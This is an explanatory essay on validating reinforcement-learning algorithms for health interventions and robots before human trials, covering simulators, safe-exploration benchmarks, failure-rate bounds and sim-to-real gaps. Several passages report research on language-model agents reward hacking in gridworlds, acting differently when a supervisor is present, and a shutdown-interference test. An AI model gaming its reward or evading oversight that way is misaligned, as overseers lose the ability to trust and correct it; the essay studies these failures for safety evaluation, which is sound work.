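# From Synthetic Benchmarks to Human Trials: Validating Learning Algorithms Before They Meet People

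## From simulated tests to tests on people: the terms and the problem

A learning algorithm is a program whose behaviour comes from data or experience rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers usually test such a program first in simulators, on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score) and on records from earlier studies, where it can't affect anyone. If the program is meant to advise, remind or treat people, someone eventually has to let it act on a person. What evidence should they have before they do, especially if the program can keep changing its behaviour afterwards?

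*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (October 2026) is a fairly typical case. It concerns an algorithm for twice-daily suggestions to be physically active. To compare several candidate algorithms before an upcoming trial, the researchers built a simulator from the records of an earlier study, ADAPT. That study was a micro-randomised trial, in which the app's next action is randomly selected many times for each participant.

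Forty-three people had finished ADAPT's 12-week active phase. The researchers excluded eight because they lacked usable wristband or survey data, and seven more because their scores on one survey measure stayed so high that they did not resemble the people the algorithm is meant for, leaving 28. Step counts replace the new trial's measure of active minutes where ADAPT lacked it. When the simulator imitates a participant, the algorithm's starting assumptions come only from the other participants' data, so it gains no advantage from having already seen that person's data.

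Suppose one candidate beats the rest in this simulator. Someone must then decide whether to run it on the trial's real participants. Holding back each person's data keeps the algorithm from, in effect, seeing the answers before the test. It does not show whether 28 people represent the next group well, or how people would react to a sequence of suggestions that nobody in ADAPT received. A poor activity suggestion does little harm. The same decision is more serious for an algorithm that sets insulin doses, which developers can also try first on simulated patients with diabetes, because a wrong dose could injure someone.

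### How such an algorithm learns

*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the basic terms for a program that prompts people to brush their teeth. At each decision point, the program takes in a state, a summary of the person's current situation, and picks an action, which is either to send a prompt or not to send one. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, and it need not choose the same action every time. The toothbrushing policy uses the state to calculate a probability, then sends a prompt with that probability. Afterwards, the program receives a reward, a number that here accounts for both brushing quality and the burden on the participant.

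Reinforcement learning means learning a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. In its glossary of digital health terms, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two parts of this process: exploitation, in which the program relies on past experience, and exploration, in which it makes new choices.

Formally, the program looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

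R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0 only the next reward matters, and the program is a contextual bandit. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025), which describes a bandit for app notifications about salt in the diet of people with high blood pressure, calls this the most common type in trials of digital interventions.

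A bandit does not model delayed effects, such as a prompt today making a person less responsive tomorrow. Trella and colleagues expected such effects but still chose a bandit, because 140 noisy decision points per participant were too few to estimate them well. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the reward in this line of work is often a short-term stand-in for health. Raising it may not do any lasting good, so an algorithm can achieve what its designers specified, both in the simulator and on people, without making anyone healthier.

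The toothbrushing program was adaptive, meaning that it kept changing during use, in its case through an update every Sunday. Developers fix a locked algorithm before anyone uses it. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, defines a locked algorithm as one that returns the same result whenever it gets the same input. An adaptive one may return different results before and after an update. This wording suits a program that reads scans better than a policy that chooses actions at random according to probabilities, since such a policy can produce two different actions from the same state without having learnt anything in between. If the policy is locked, the probabilities stay fixed. The software that the FDA had cleared by 2019 was typically locked.

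### Why an adaptive algorithm is harder to vouch for

A locked program stays the same after it passes its tests, so its developers know what they released even if its surroundings change.

An adaptive program has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that doesn't look best given the data so far. The simplest methods do this by occasionally picking an action at random. In a program that sends reminders, this leads to some pointless messages. But a program that sets insulin doses could choose one that looks wrong given the data, so its designers must limit in advance what it may try.

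A learning program updates on the responses of the people it has already served, so two runs with different participants can end in different policies. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) shows that many standard statistical estimates can be inconsistent under such adaptive algorithms. They may not settle on the right value however many people enrol, and a repeat of the trial can give a different answer. Roughly, this is because chance differences early in a trial affect which data the algorithm collects later. If the first participants happen to respond well to evening messages, the algorithm may send more of them and learn little about morning messages, while in a second trial the reverse could happen. The paper gives a formal condition on the algorithm under which a wide range of common analyses are provably consistent, so designers can avoid this particular problem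 if they address it before the trial starts.

People change during a trial as well. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), traditional machine learning assumes a single, unchanging distribution of situations, and its methods break down when that distribution shifts. A reminder algorithm can cause such a shift, because people get used to repeated messages or find them a burden. A missing answer may mean the person has stopped paying attention altogether.

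If a policy is updated weekly, the version in use a month after launch is about four versions away from the one the engineers tested. Engineers cannot test a version that does not exist yet, but they can examine the procedure that will produce it and the limits on that procedure. The FDA's discussion paper leans this way. It proposes that changes follow performance objectives and a protocol that the manufacturer sets beforehand, with monitoring in real use. The agency offered this for discussion, not as a rule.

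Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) question whether locking is the safer default. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, they argue that a system can change even when its model is locked. A chatbot with fixed parameters, for example, still behaves differently as its users' habits and prompts change. They would let medical systems keep learning and monitor them continuously. As a precedent, they cite early-stage drug trials, some of which have long used incoming results to update the rule that assigns patients to treatments. Their point about users seems right, and it means that locking provides less certainty than it appears to. The precedent is weaker support, because the part that adapts in those trials is a Bayesian statistical model with a narrow task, whereas large language models, as they acknowledge, have few theoretical guarantees.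 They also accept that the risks of continual learning might outweigh its benefits in high-risk uses such as surgical robotics.

### The usual order of tests

Published schemes for bringing medical algorithms to patients vary in their number of stages but follow much the same order. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review about choosing drugs for a heart-rhythm disorder, lists six: development on stored data, validation on data from other places and times, a silent trial, an early clinical study, a randomised trial, and surveillance. Algorithms that choose actions usually also need a simulator near the start, because stored records cannot show what would have followed an action that nobody took. Merging some stages gives five steps.

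| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Synthetic testbed (a simulator, benchmark or other artificial environment) | It exposes faults and ranks candidates at no risk to anyone, within the range of behaviour that its builders put in. |
| Stored data | Records of real people test the algorithm on cases that nobody invented. |
| Silent trial (the algorithm runs on live data in its intended setting, but nobody who could act on its outputs sees them) | It shows whether the data arrive complete and on time, and whether performance holds up on current patients. |
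| First human trial (the first study in which the outputs affect people) | It shows how people respond to the algorithm, and what good or harm follows. |
| Wider use, with monitoring | It brings in people and places that the trials missed, and gives slow or rare problems time to appear. |

The later steps reveal problems that the earlier ones cannot. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, describes a program that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The program was as accurate as specialists on a large set of stored images. It failed in clinics in Thailand because poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. A silent trial in the same clinics would probably have revealed the bad images and slow connections. It would have revealed less about the disruption,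 because nurses don't wait for the program's results in a silent trial.

This order fits adaptive algorithms badly at the silent trial. The review of heart-rhythm drugs specifies a locked model for this step, and so does *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, which lists what the step measures: data availability, missing values, drift, delays and the frequency of alerts. An algorithm that learns from the results of its own actions cannot do so in a silent trial, because nobody receives its prompts or doses. The trial can still check its data feed. Off-policy evaluation is a partial substitute that uses stored records made under one policy to estimate how a new policy would have performed. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper, treats off-policy evaluation and the silent trial as the two crucial checks before an experiment on patients. But the loop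 of acting, observing and updating still runs for the first time either in a simulator or on people.

Many medical algorithms never complete the sequence. Rosenthal and colleagues cite reviews that found 41 randomised trials of machine-learning interventions worldwide in 2022 and 86 by 2024. They also cite a study of 521 FDA-approved medical AI devices, more than 40 per cent of which lacked clinical validation data. A review of silent trials found large differences in how researchers run them and a lack of clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

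### The dilemma of first exposure

In the United States, the principles for deciding when research may put people at risk come from the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979 (the Department of Health and Human Services publishes it as *Read the Belmont Report*). The first of its three principles, respect for persons, means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. The second, beneficence, means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. The third, justice, concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets its benefits.

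Informed consent follows from respect for persons, and the commission divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Volunteers should know the procedures, purposes, risks and alternatives, understand them, and agree without coercion or undue influence. An ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people and judges, among other things, whether the risks are justified. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB).

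Several of the commission's instructions to such committees apply to simulators, though the commission did not have them in mind. Reviewers should ask whether a study needs human subjects at all. Researchers should reduce the risks to those necessary for the study's objective. Reviewers should also check the investigators' estimates of harm and benefit against known facts or other available studies. For a new learning algorithm, most of those facts come from the earlier steps in the table.

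Simulated tests cannot establish how soon reminders begin to annoy people, or whether a patient will follow advice from a phone at two in the morning. Somebody has to observe people to learn these things. The Belmont Report describes the general difficulty in its discussion of beneficence: "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and people who take part in the learning may come to harm. If a review board required evidence of safety in people before any first trial, it could never approve one. If it accepted simulation alone, it would be relying on the builders' assumptions about the very facts the trial is supposed to find.

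Tests can expose people to an algorithm to different degrees. The National Academies describe building models of users through repeated rounds of study that may begin with "Wizard of Oz" sessions. In these sessions, a hidden human operates the system while the participant uses it. Researchers can learn a good deal about participants' reactions this way before any algorithm makes a decision, but they learn nothing yet about the decisions the algorithm would make.

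Computer scientists have described a similar problem with machines that learn. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, called it safe exploration. Every autonomous learning agent must sometimes take actions whose consequences it cannot predict well, and outside a video game some of those consequences are irreversible. A cleaning robot, for example, should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers could often prevent known disasters with hand-written rules, such as by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too near the ground. Amodei, Olah and colleagues doubted that this would work for more complex tasks, where nobody can list every failure in advance.

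They reviewed several remedies. Designers can penalise rare disasters as well as low average reward, or start the agent from expert demonstrations so that it has less to explore. They can also restrict it to situations where it could recover from even the worst action. A trusted policy or a human can check risky actions first, though an agent may act too often or too fast for a human to keep up. Applying these remedies to people takes some care. Engineers can calculate how much time a quadcopter high above the ground has to recover from a mistake, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how many messages a participant will tolerate before deleting the app.

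The paper also proposed moving as much exploration as possible into simulators. It said that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations, but that an agent might learn about dangers in simulation and then act more cautiously in the world. An agent can only learn this way about dangers that the simulator includes. A simulator built from the records of 28 people contains the reactions those people happened to have, plus whatever its builders thought to add.

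## What a result in a synthetic testbed proves

Researchers who study safe learning have built testbeds that present a program with known dangers and count how often it fails to avoid them. Most of these benchmarks involve simulated robots, not medicine. But their rules are explicit, so it is fairly easy to work out what a simulated record with no failures proves, and the same arithmetic applies to programs that send reminders or set insulin doses.

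### From grids to simulated robots

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an early collection of tests from DeepMind, places a program, usually called an agent, on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent moves one square at a time, losing a point per step and gaining 50 for reaching a goal. It receives that reward but not a second, hidden score, which the designers wrote to reflect what they actually wanted. In one grid, the short route to the goal pushes a box into a corner. The agent can't get the box out again, so the hidden score drops by ten points while the reward is unaffected. In another, stepping on a certain square brings a punishment only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes (runs from start to finish). The two agents tested learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever it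 differed from the reward.

Researchers still use these grids, now often with language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models text versions of the grids without describing the goal or the dangers. In the supervisor test, GPT-5-mini averaged about 28 points of visible reward and 13 of hidden score. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) restates five of the grid problems as office and software tasks, such as moving a database.

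OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) uses simulated physics instead of a grid. A robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards make 18 tests. The layout changes at random before every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. By default, each time step with an unsafe contact adds one unit of cost.

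Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, appeared in 2023, after a software library that Safety Gym depended on stopped receiving updates. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added robots, camera input, tasks for several agents at once and a library of 16 algorithms. They warned that results might not transfer well to complex real applications, and that they had not fully covered safety constraints specific to working with people. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses Safety-Gymnasium as a standard testbed, and Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call it the most widely used testbed for continuous control.

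CRAX is a faster benchmark in the same style. Its main comparison took two weeks on one graphics processor, where Safety-Gymnasium would have taken nearly a year. This speed let Tomilin and colleagues check how far to trust a benchmark score. Training the same algorithm again from a different random start can give quite different results. With two training runs per algorithm, the 95% margin of error was about 90% of the average score, and with five runs it was still 22%. None of the seven safety methods they tested was consistently best. The method that stayed within the safety limit most often, in 96% of settings, earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two of 24 settings.

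### The constrained decision problem

A designer could discourage dangerous behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, object that nobody can tell in advance how large the penalty should be. If it is too small the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing. They proposed keeping the two apart and treating safety as a limit:

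maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected total reward over an episode, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is a limit that a person chooses. In Safety-Gymnasium tests, d is commonly 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, call a policy safe if its cost averages less than 25 over 128 episodes.

Ray and colleagues also recommended counting the safety violations an agent commits during training, not only those of the finished policy. Violations during training matter little in practice for a locked algorithm trained in a simulator, but they matter a good deal for an adaptive one, which continues to train on people.

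The weakness of this definition is that it limits only the expected cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within the limit of 25, but one episode in ten has four times the permitted cost. *SteinGate* (2026) also objects that a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. An insulin program could satisfy a limit on the average number of dangerous lows per patient even if a few patients suffered nearly all of them.

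Tetteh and Fleming therefore also measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. On one navigation task, a standard algorithm averaged 19 overall and 139 in its worst tenth. On a task that involved pushing a box, their own algorithm averaged 20 overall and 204 in its worst tenth. These are the clearest examples of high costs that an overall average conceals. Most of the policies in their first comparison also exceeded the limit on average cost, so they would have failed the usual test.

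Tightening the limit did not reliably help. On navigation tasks dense with hazards, the agents largely stopped pursuing the task before their worst episodes became acceptable, but on several simulated running tasks the researchers found policies both safe and effective. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets a stricter cost limit of zero. Because costs can't be negative, an average of exactly zero requires zero cost in every episode, but this is hard to achieve and a finite number of test episodes can't confirm it.

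### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the developers forget about averages and define a failure as something that must not happen at all. They run the algorithm n times in the simulator, independently, and see no failures. If the failure rate in the simulator is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

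(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Dividing 3 by 3,000 clean runs gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This means that developers who used the method repeatedly would get a bound that was too low at most one time in twenty.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives the general formula for any number of failures. By that formula, a single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The formula works for any simulator because it uses only the counts of runs and failures. The paper also shows that developers who test several policies and keep the best must correct the bound, since one policy may have a clean record by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the candidates.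 With ten candidates, the bound for one that had 3,000 clean runs rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%.

None of this is a serious obstacle, because simulated runs take little compute. The problem is the assumption that the simulator matches reality, which Vincent and colleagues state and say never holds exactly. Without it, the 0.1% applies only to the simulator. Three thousand runs on simulated copies of the 28 people from ADAPT, the activity study whose records were used to build a simulator, would give a precise failure rate, but only for a world made up of those 28 people.

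To carry the result over to the real world, one needs a measure of how far apart the two worlds are. Call the probabilities of complete runs in the simulator P and the corresponding probabilities in reality Q. The total variation distance between them is the largest disagreement about the probability of any event:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events A, of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the two worlds behave identically and 1 if they have nothing in common. A failure is one of the events, so

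real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + TV(P, Q)

If the distance between the simulator and reality is 0.05, then 3,000 simulated runs without a failure bound the real failure rate at 5.1%, about fifty times the 0.1% bound for the simulator alone. This is the worst case, in which the entire difference between the two consists of additional failures in reality. But a danger that the builders left out of the simulator has this effect, because it can occur only in reality.

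A distance of 0.05 may sound like a poor simulator. In fact it would be an extremely good one, because small errors add up over a run. Imagine the two worlds running side by side from the same starting point. Suppose that at each step, given the same history so far, their probabilities for what happens next differ by a distance of at most ε. One can then pair the two runs so that they stay identical through any given step with probability at least 1 − ε, and through all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. The distance between complete runs is therefore at most

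1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

The toothbrushing program had 140 decision points per participant (T = 140), so with ε = 0.001 the distance can reach about 0.13. Keeping it to 0.05 would require a simulator accurate to within about 0.0004 at every step. A model of people's responses to phone messages is very unlikely to come close to that accuracy. Differences between the simulated participants and those who actually enrol are a further source of error.

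| Clean runs | Bound if the simulator is exact | Bound at a distance of 0.05 | Bound at a distance of 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 13.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% | 13.01% |

Beyond the first few hundred runs, further simulation hardly changes the right-hand columns.

### When the algorithm learns during the run

The argument also holds for an adaptive algorithm, which changes its policy as it runs. The code that changes the policy is fixed, and it determines the probabilities of the next action from the history so far. The same code runs in the testbed and the trial, so as long as the two histories match, the action probabilities match too. All of ε therefore comes from differences in how people and their surroundings respond, and the formula is unchanged.

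It is harder to satisfy, though. The value of ε has to hold for every history that learning might lead to, including sequences of messages or doses unlike anything in the builders' data. A run also has to contain all of the learning. If an algorithm pools data from 50 participants with 140 decision points each, what happens to the last participant depends on the responses of the first, so one run is a whole simulated trial of 7,000 steps. With ε still at 0.001, the formula then allows a distance of 0.999, and a clean record guarantees practically nothing. The bound also covers only the period that the developers simulated. If the algorithm goes on learning after that, they need a new argument.

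These figures are upper limits, and the real distance may be much smaller. Errors can cancel, and many don't affect safety. Total variation is also a harsh measure because it counts a tiny shift in every step count as heavily as a large one. Some robotics researchers prefer the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the outcomes move.

Simulation alone can't determine the distance between P and Q, whichever measure is used. More simulated runs improve the estimate of P but give no information about Q. The same 3,000 clean runs could occur whether or not the real patients closely resemble the simulated ones. *SPiDR* (2025) bounds the Wasserstein distance for robots partly from the spread among many varied simulations. But that spread limits the distance to reality only if reality lies within or near the simulations' range, which the simulations can't establish.

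*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) calls finding the exact gap between a simulator and the real system "(likely) impossible to solve as posed" and estimates it from samples instead. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) describes a correction for the gap that holds with a stated probability. Engineers who have a robot can compare it with the simulator in real trials, which mostly takes effort. When the missing observations are of patients, collecting them may require the same trial that the simulation was supposed to justify. The National Academies list whether anyone can bound the difference between training conditions and conditions in use as an open research question.

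### How optimisation finds the simulator's mistakes

So far the simulator's errors have been a fixed nuisance. They get worse when developers use the same simulator to choose the policy. Write the score of a policy in the simulator as

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. Searching for the highest J_sim favours policies that are really good, but it also favours policies that the simulator overrates. Take 100 policies of exactly equal real value, and suppose that the simulator's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. On average, the policy with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 100 policies.

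Suppose the builders of an activity simulator left out the fact that people get tired of messages, because they had no data on it. Every message then has some chance of doing good and no chance of doing harm, so the best policy is to send one at every opportunity. The error might have been small under the policy that produced the original data, if that policy sent few messages, but training leads the algorithm to send many, which is where the error is large. For the same reason, a distance between simulator and reality measured under an old policy may not apply to the new one.

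Testing the winner on fresh simulated runs does not fix this. Fresh runs remove the effect of chance, which the correction for several candidates addresses, but the simulator's error is the same in every run. A second simulator, built by other people from other data, is a better check, though the two may share some errors.

An adaptive algorithm could in principle correct a bad policy once it receives real responses, but only if the reward measured the harm that policy caused. Even then, the first participants would be harmed before the algorithm corrected it.

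Çağatan and Zhao's experiments show a similar problem, but the fault is in the reward rather than the simulated world. In a grid that represents a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares, collecting points for one of them without completing the course. The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and in some cases fell, so the training widened the gap between the two, which a safety test is meant to detect.

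### Correlations that a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark can also mislead even if its contents are correct, because it lacks the cases that would separate a good algorithm from a bad one. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and their colleagues on programs that classify images and text. Their medical example is a program that learned to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A program that relies on the tube will do well on such X-rays and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

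Developers often test for this kind of fault by trying a program on data from a new source, such as another hospital. Many of these benchmarks show a pattern called "accuracy on the line", in which programs that do better on the original data also do better on the new data. Salaudeen and Koyejo call such benchmarks misspecified because they can't be used to tell which programs depend on misleading correlations, whereas some researchers have taken the pattern as reassurance that these correlations matter little in practice. Salaudeen and Koyejo reason that if a program that uses every correlation it can find still does well on the new data, the misleading correlations must have held there too or done no damage. Many of the image datasets they examined from two standard collections, DomainBed and WILDS, showed the pattern.

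Their work concerns classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to agents that act. Suppose everyone in an activity simulator works during the day, so that using the phone in the evening nearly always coincides with having free time. An algorithm that responds to free time and one that responds to phone use will earn nearly the same score, however many simulated people the developers add, but they will behave differently with a real participant who works nights.

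The robot benchmarks leave out the more basic problem of recognising objects. In Safety Gym, each of the robot's distance sensors detects only one kind of object, so the agent never has to work out whether the thing ahead is a hazard or a goal. CRAX offers camera images as an alternative. When Tomilin and colleagues used them, every method they tried earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the cost limit, and none learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. Randomising the layout, as these suites do, tests only whether an agent can cope with familiar objects in new places.

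### Testbeds as a way of rejecting candidates

Leike and colleagues had a more modest purpose in mind than certifying that an agent is safe. They suggested that their grids could serve as "minimal safety checks": an algorithm that misbehaves in a very simple setting is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one. This seems to be the best defence of synthetic testbeds, and the total variation argument supports it, because the inequality also works in the other direction:

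real failure rate ≥ simulated failure rate − TV(P, Q)

A rough simulator can be good enough to reject an algorithm but nowhere near good enough to approve one. If an algorithm fails in 40% of simulated runs and the distance is 0.13, it will fail in at least 27% of real ones, and the developers can drop it without knowing the distance precisely. When the simulated failure rate is close to zero, how high the real rate could be depends almost entirely on the distance.

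A developer can also reject a model for the wrong reason. GPT-5-mini scored badly in a grid where the position of some lava changes between training and testing, but its written reasoning shows that in at least one episode it had misjudged whether it was in line with a gap. That is a real weakness in reading text grids, but it may have little to do with how the model would behave in another job. In a test of whether agents interfere with being switched off, one version of the Qwen3 model got a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the square that shuts it down for an object to pick up and walked straight into it. Çağatan and Zhao discovered this mistake by reading what the model had written at each step. The scores alone were not good grounds for rejecting GPT-5-mini or trusting that version of Qwen3.

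Testbeds reveal more faults if their builders deliberately include suspected dangers. The National Academies note that few public datasets exist for safety-critical uses, and recommend dividing each task into scenarios and rating how much harm could result in each. An algorithm should then keep the risk acceptable across a range of assumptions about how common the scenarios are. For an activity app, one scenario could be a participant who ignores every message after the first week. Developers can check whether the algorithm responds by sending more messages before anyone enrols, without knowing how many such participants there will be.

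## How robotics measures the gap between simulation and reality

Robot engineers can compare a simulator with reality directly. They put a block on a table and a copy of it in the same place in the simulator, run the same policy in both, and check whether the results agree. If the robot drops the block, they can pick it up and try again. Because real trials are so easy to repeat, robotics has some of the most detailed measurements of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between an algorithm's performance in a simulator and its performance in the world.

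Most of the recent measurements concern robot arms that pick up, push or pack objects. The policies that control the arms are neural networks that turn camera images, often with a written instruction, into movements. They learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from rewards, and they do not change during the tests. A policy that kept learning during the tests would be harder to measure in all the ways described below.

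### Where the gap comes from

A simulator calculates how objects slide, bend and grip from quantities such as mass, stiffness and friction, and a small error in one of these can determine whether a grasp holds. Soft objects are especially hard to simulate. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) could not get IsaacLab, a widely used simulator, to handle a plush toy stably, and they had to represent a rope as a chain of jointed pieces.

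The robot's cameras are another source of error. Zhang and colleagues scanned their workspace with a phone, which recorded colours differently from the robot's cameras. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that errors came from differences people would hardly notice, such as slightly different lighting or missing shadows between objects. They tested this by having a robot act in the real world while its policy received simulated images, and found that the mismatch in appearance was the main source of error in their set-up.

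Delay matters too, because many simulators pause while the policy computes its next action, but the real world keeps moving. If an arm moves at half a metre per second and the policy responds to an image that is a tenth of a second old, the arm is five centimetres from where the image shows it.

Some of the disagreement between simulation and reality comes from variation in the real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that real trials from the same starting position can end differently, because nobody can control the lighting or the placement of an object perfectly. Even an excellent simulator would therefore mispredict some individual trials.

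### Fitting the simulator and randomising it

One remedy is system identification, which means fitting the simulator to measurements. Engineers record a real object in motion and run the same motion in the simulator with a first guess at the unknown quantities, θ. They then adjust θ to reduce the mismatch:

choose θ to minimise the sum over time of ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t; θ)‖²

Here x is the position of the tracked points. A careful engineer then checks the result against a recording not used in the fit.

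Zhang and colleagues filmed a person handling the toy and the rope. They modelled each object as many small masses joined by springs, and a program adjusted the springs until the simulated object moved like the one in the video. They also fitted a formula that converts the phone's colours into those of the robot's cameras. They then removed each fit in turn to see what it contributed. When they gave all the toy's springs the same stiffness, the correlation between simulated and real success rates fell from 0.94 to 0.69 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). When the task was pushing a T-shaped block, using the wrong friction made almost no difference, but leaving out the colour correction lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.53. Which error matters most seems to depend heavily on the task.

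A good fit can also hide errors that cancel. The force needed to push a block slowly across a table is proportional to its mass times its friction coefficient. A simulator with half the true mass and twice the true friction will reproduce every slow push but predict only half the force needed to lift the block.

The other standard remedy, domain randomisation, accepts that nobody will find the exact values. Engineers choose a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, mass, lighting or delay. Before each training episode, the program draws new values from these ranges, and training looks for the policy with the best average result over all the draws:

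maximise over π the average of J(π, θ), with θ drawn at random from the chosen ranges

Researchers hope that a policy that works in thousands of slightly different simulated worlds will also work in the real one. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) is the best-known example. The researchers trained a policy entirely in simulation, widening the range of simulated conditions as it improved. The real hand then solved the cube in 60% of attempts with easier scrambles and 20% with the hardest. The network had a memory, so it could adjust to the physics during an attempt even though its weights were fixed.

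The real values still have to lie within or near the simulated ranges, and very wide ranges can make a task too hard to learn or the policy too cautious. Varying friction also does not add events that the simulation leaves out, such as a person reaching across the table.

### A correct ranking can come with wrong success rates

Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 30% and 40% of real trials but in 40%, 60% and 80% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks them correctly, and the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is a perfect 1. But someone who relied on the simulated results would expect the best policy to fail in 20% of real trials, when it actually fails in 60%.

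A developer choosing the best of several policies needs only their ranking. Someone deciding whether a policy is good enough to use needs its success rate, so the simulator must be calibrated, meaning that its success rates match the real ones. Many papers report the Pearson correlation and the mean maximum rank violation, which measures ranking errors, but neither shows whether a simulator is calibrated. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains how to compute the rank violation. For each policy, one finds the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, takes the largest gap between its real success rate and theirs, and averages these gaps over all the policies. If the simulator's only mistake in ranking four policies is to swap two whose real success rates differ by ten percentage points, the result is 0.05.

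Researchers have published many such comparisons since late 2025. Some use a conventional physics engine with scanned scenes. Others use a video model, a network that generates what the cameras would see after each action. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used one in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, and *RoboWorld* (2026) compares a video model with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) generates varied versions of real scenes, and *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a workspace from a short video. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators on the same tasks.

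| Study | Comparison with real robots | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2025 | Three tasks, 16 to 27 trials for each version of a policy | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Jain and colleagues, December 2025 | Six scenes, 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy in each | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| Choromanski and colleagues, December 2025 | Eight policies, five tasks, over 1,600 real trials | 0.86 for one policy across different changes to the scene |
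| *WorldComposer*, April 2026 | Three tasks, four types of policy | 0.91 |
| *A Practical Recipe*, June 2026 | Five policies, nine tasks, 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated trials | 0.40 to 0.79 on average, depending on the simulator |
| *RoboWorld*, July 2026 | Eight policies on the leaderboard | 0.989 |
| Sato and colleagues, August 2026 | Two tasks, 15 trials per policy on each | 0.98 and 0.99 |

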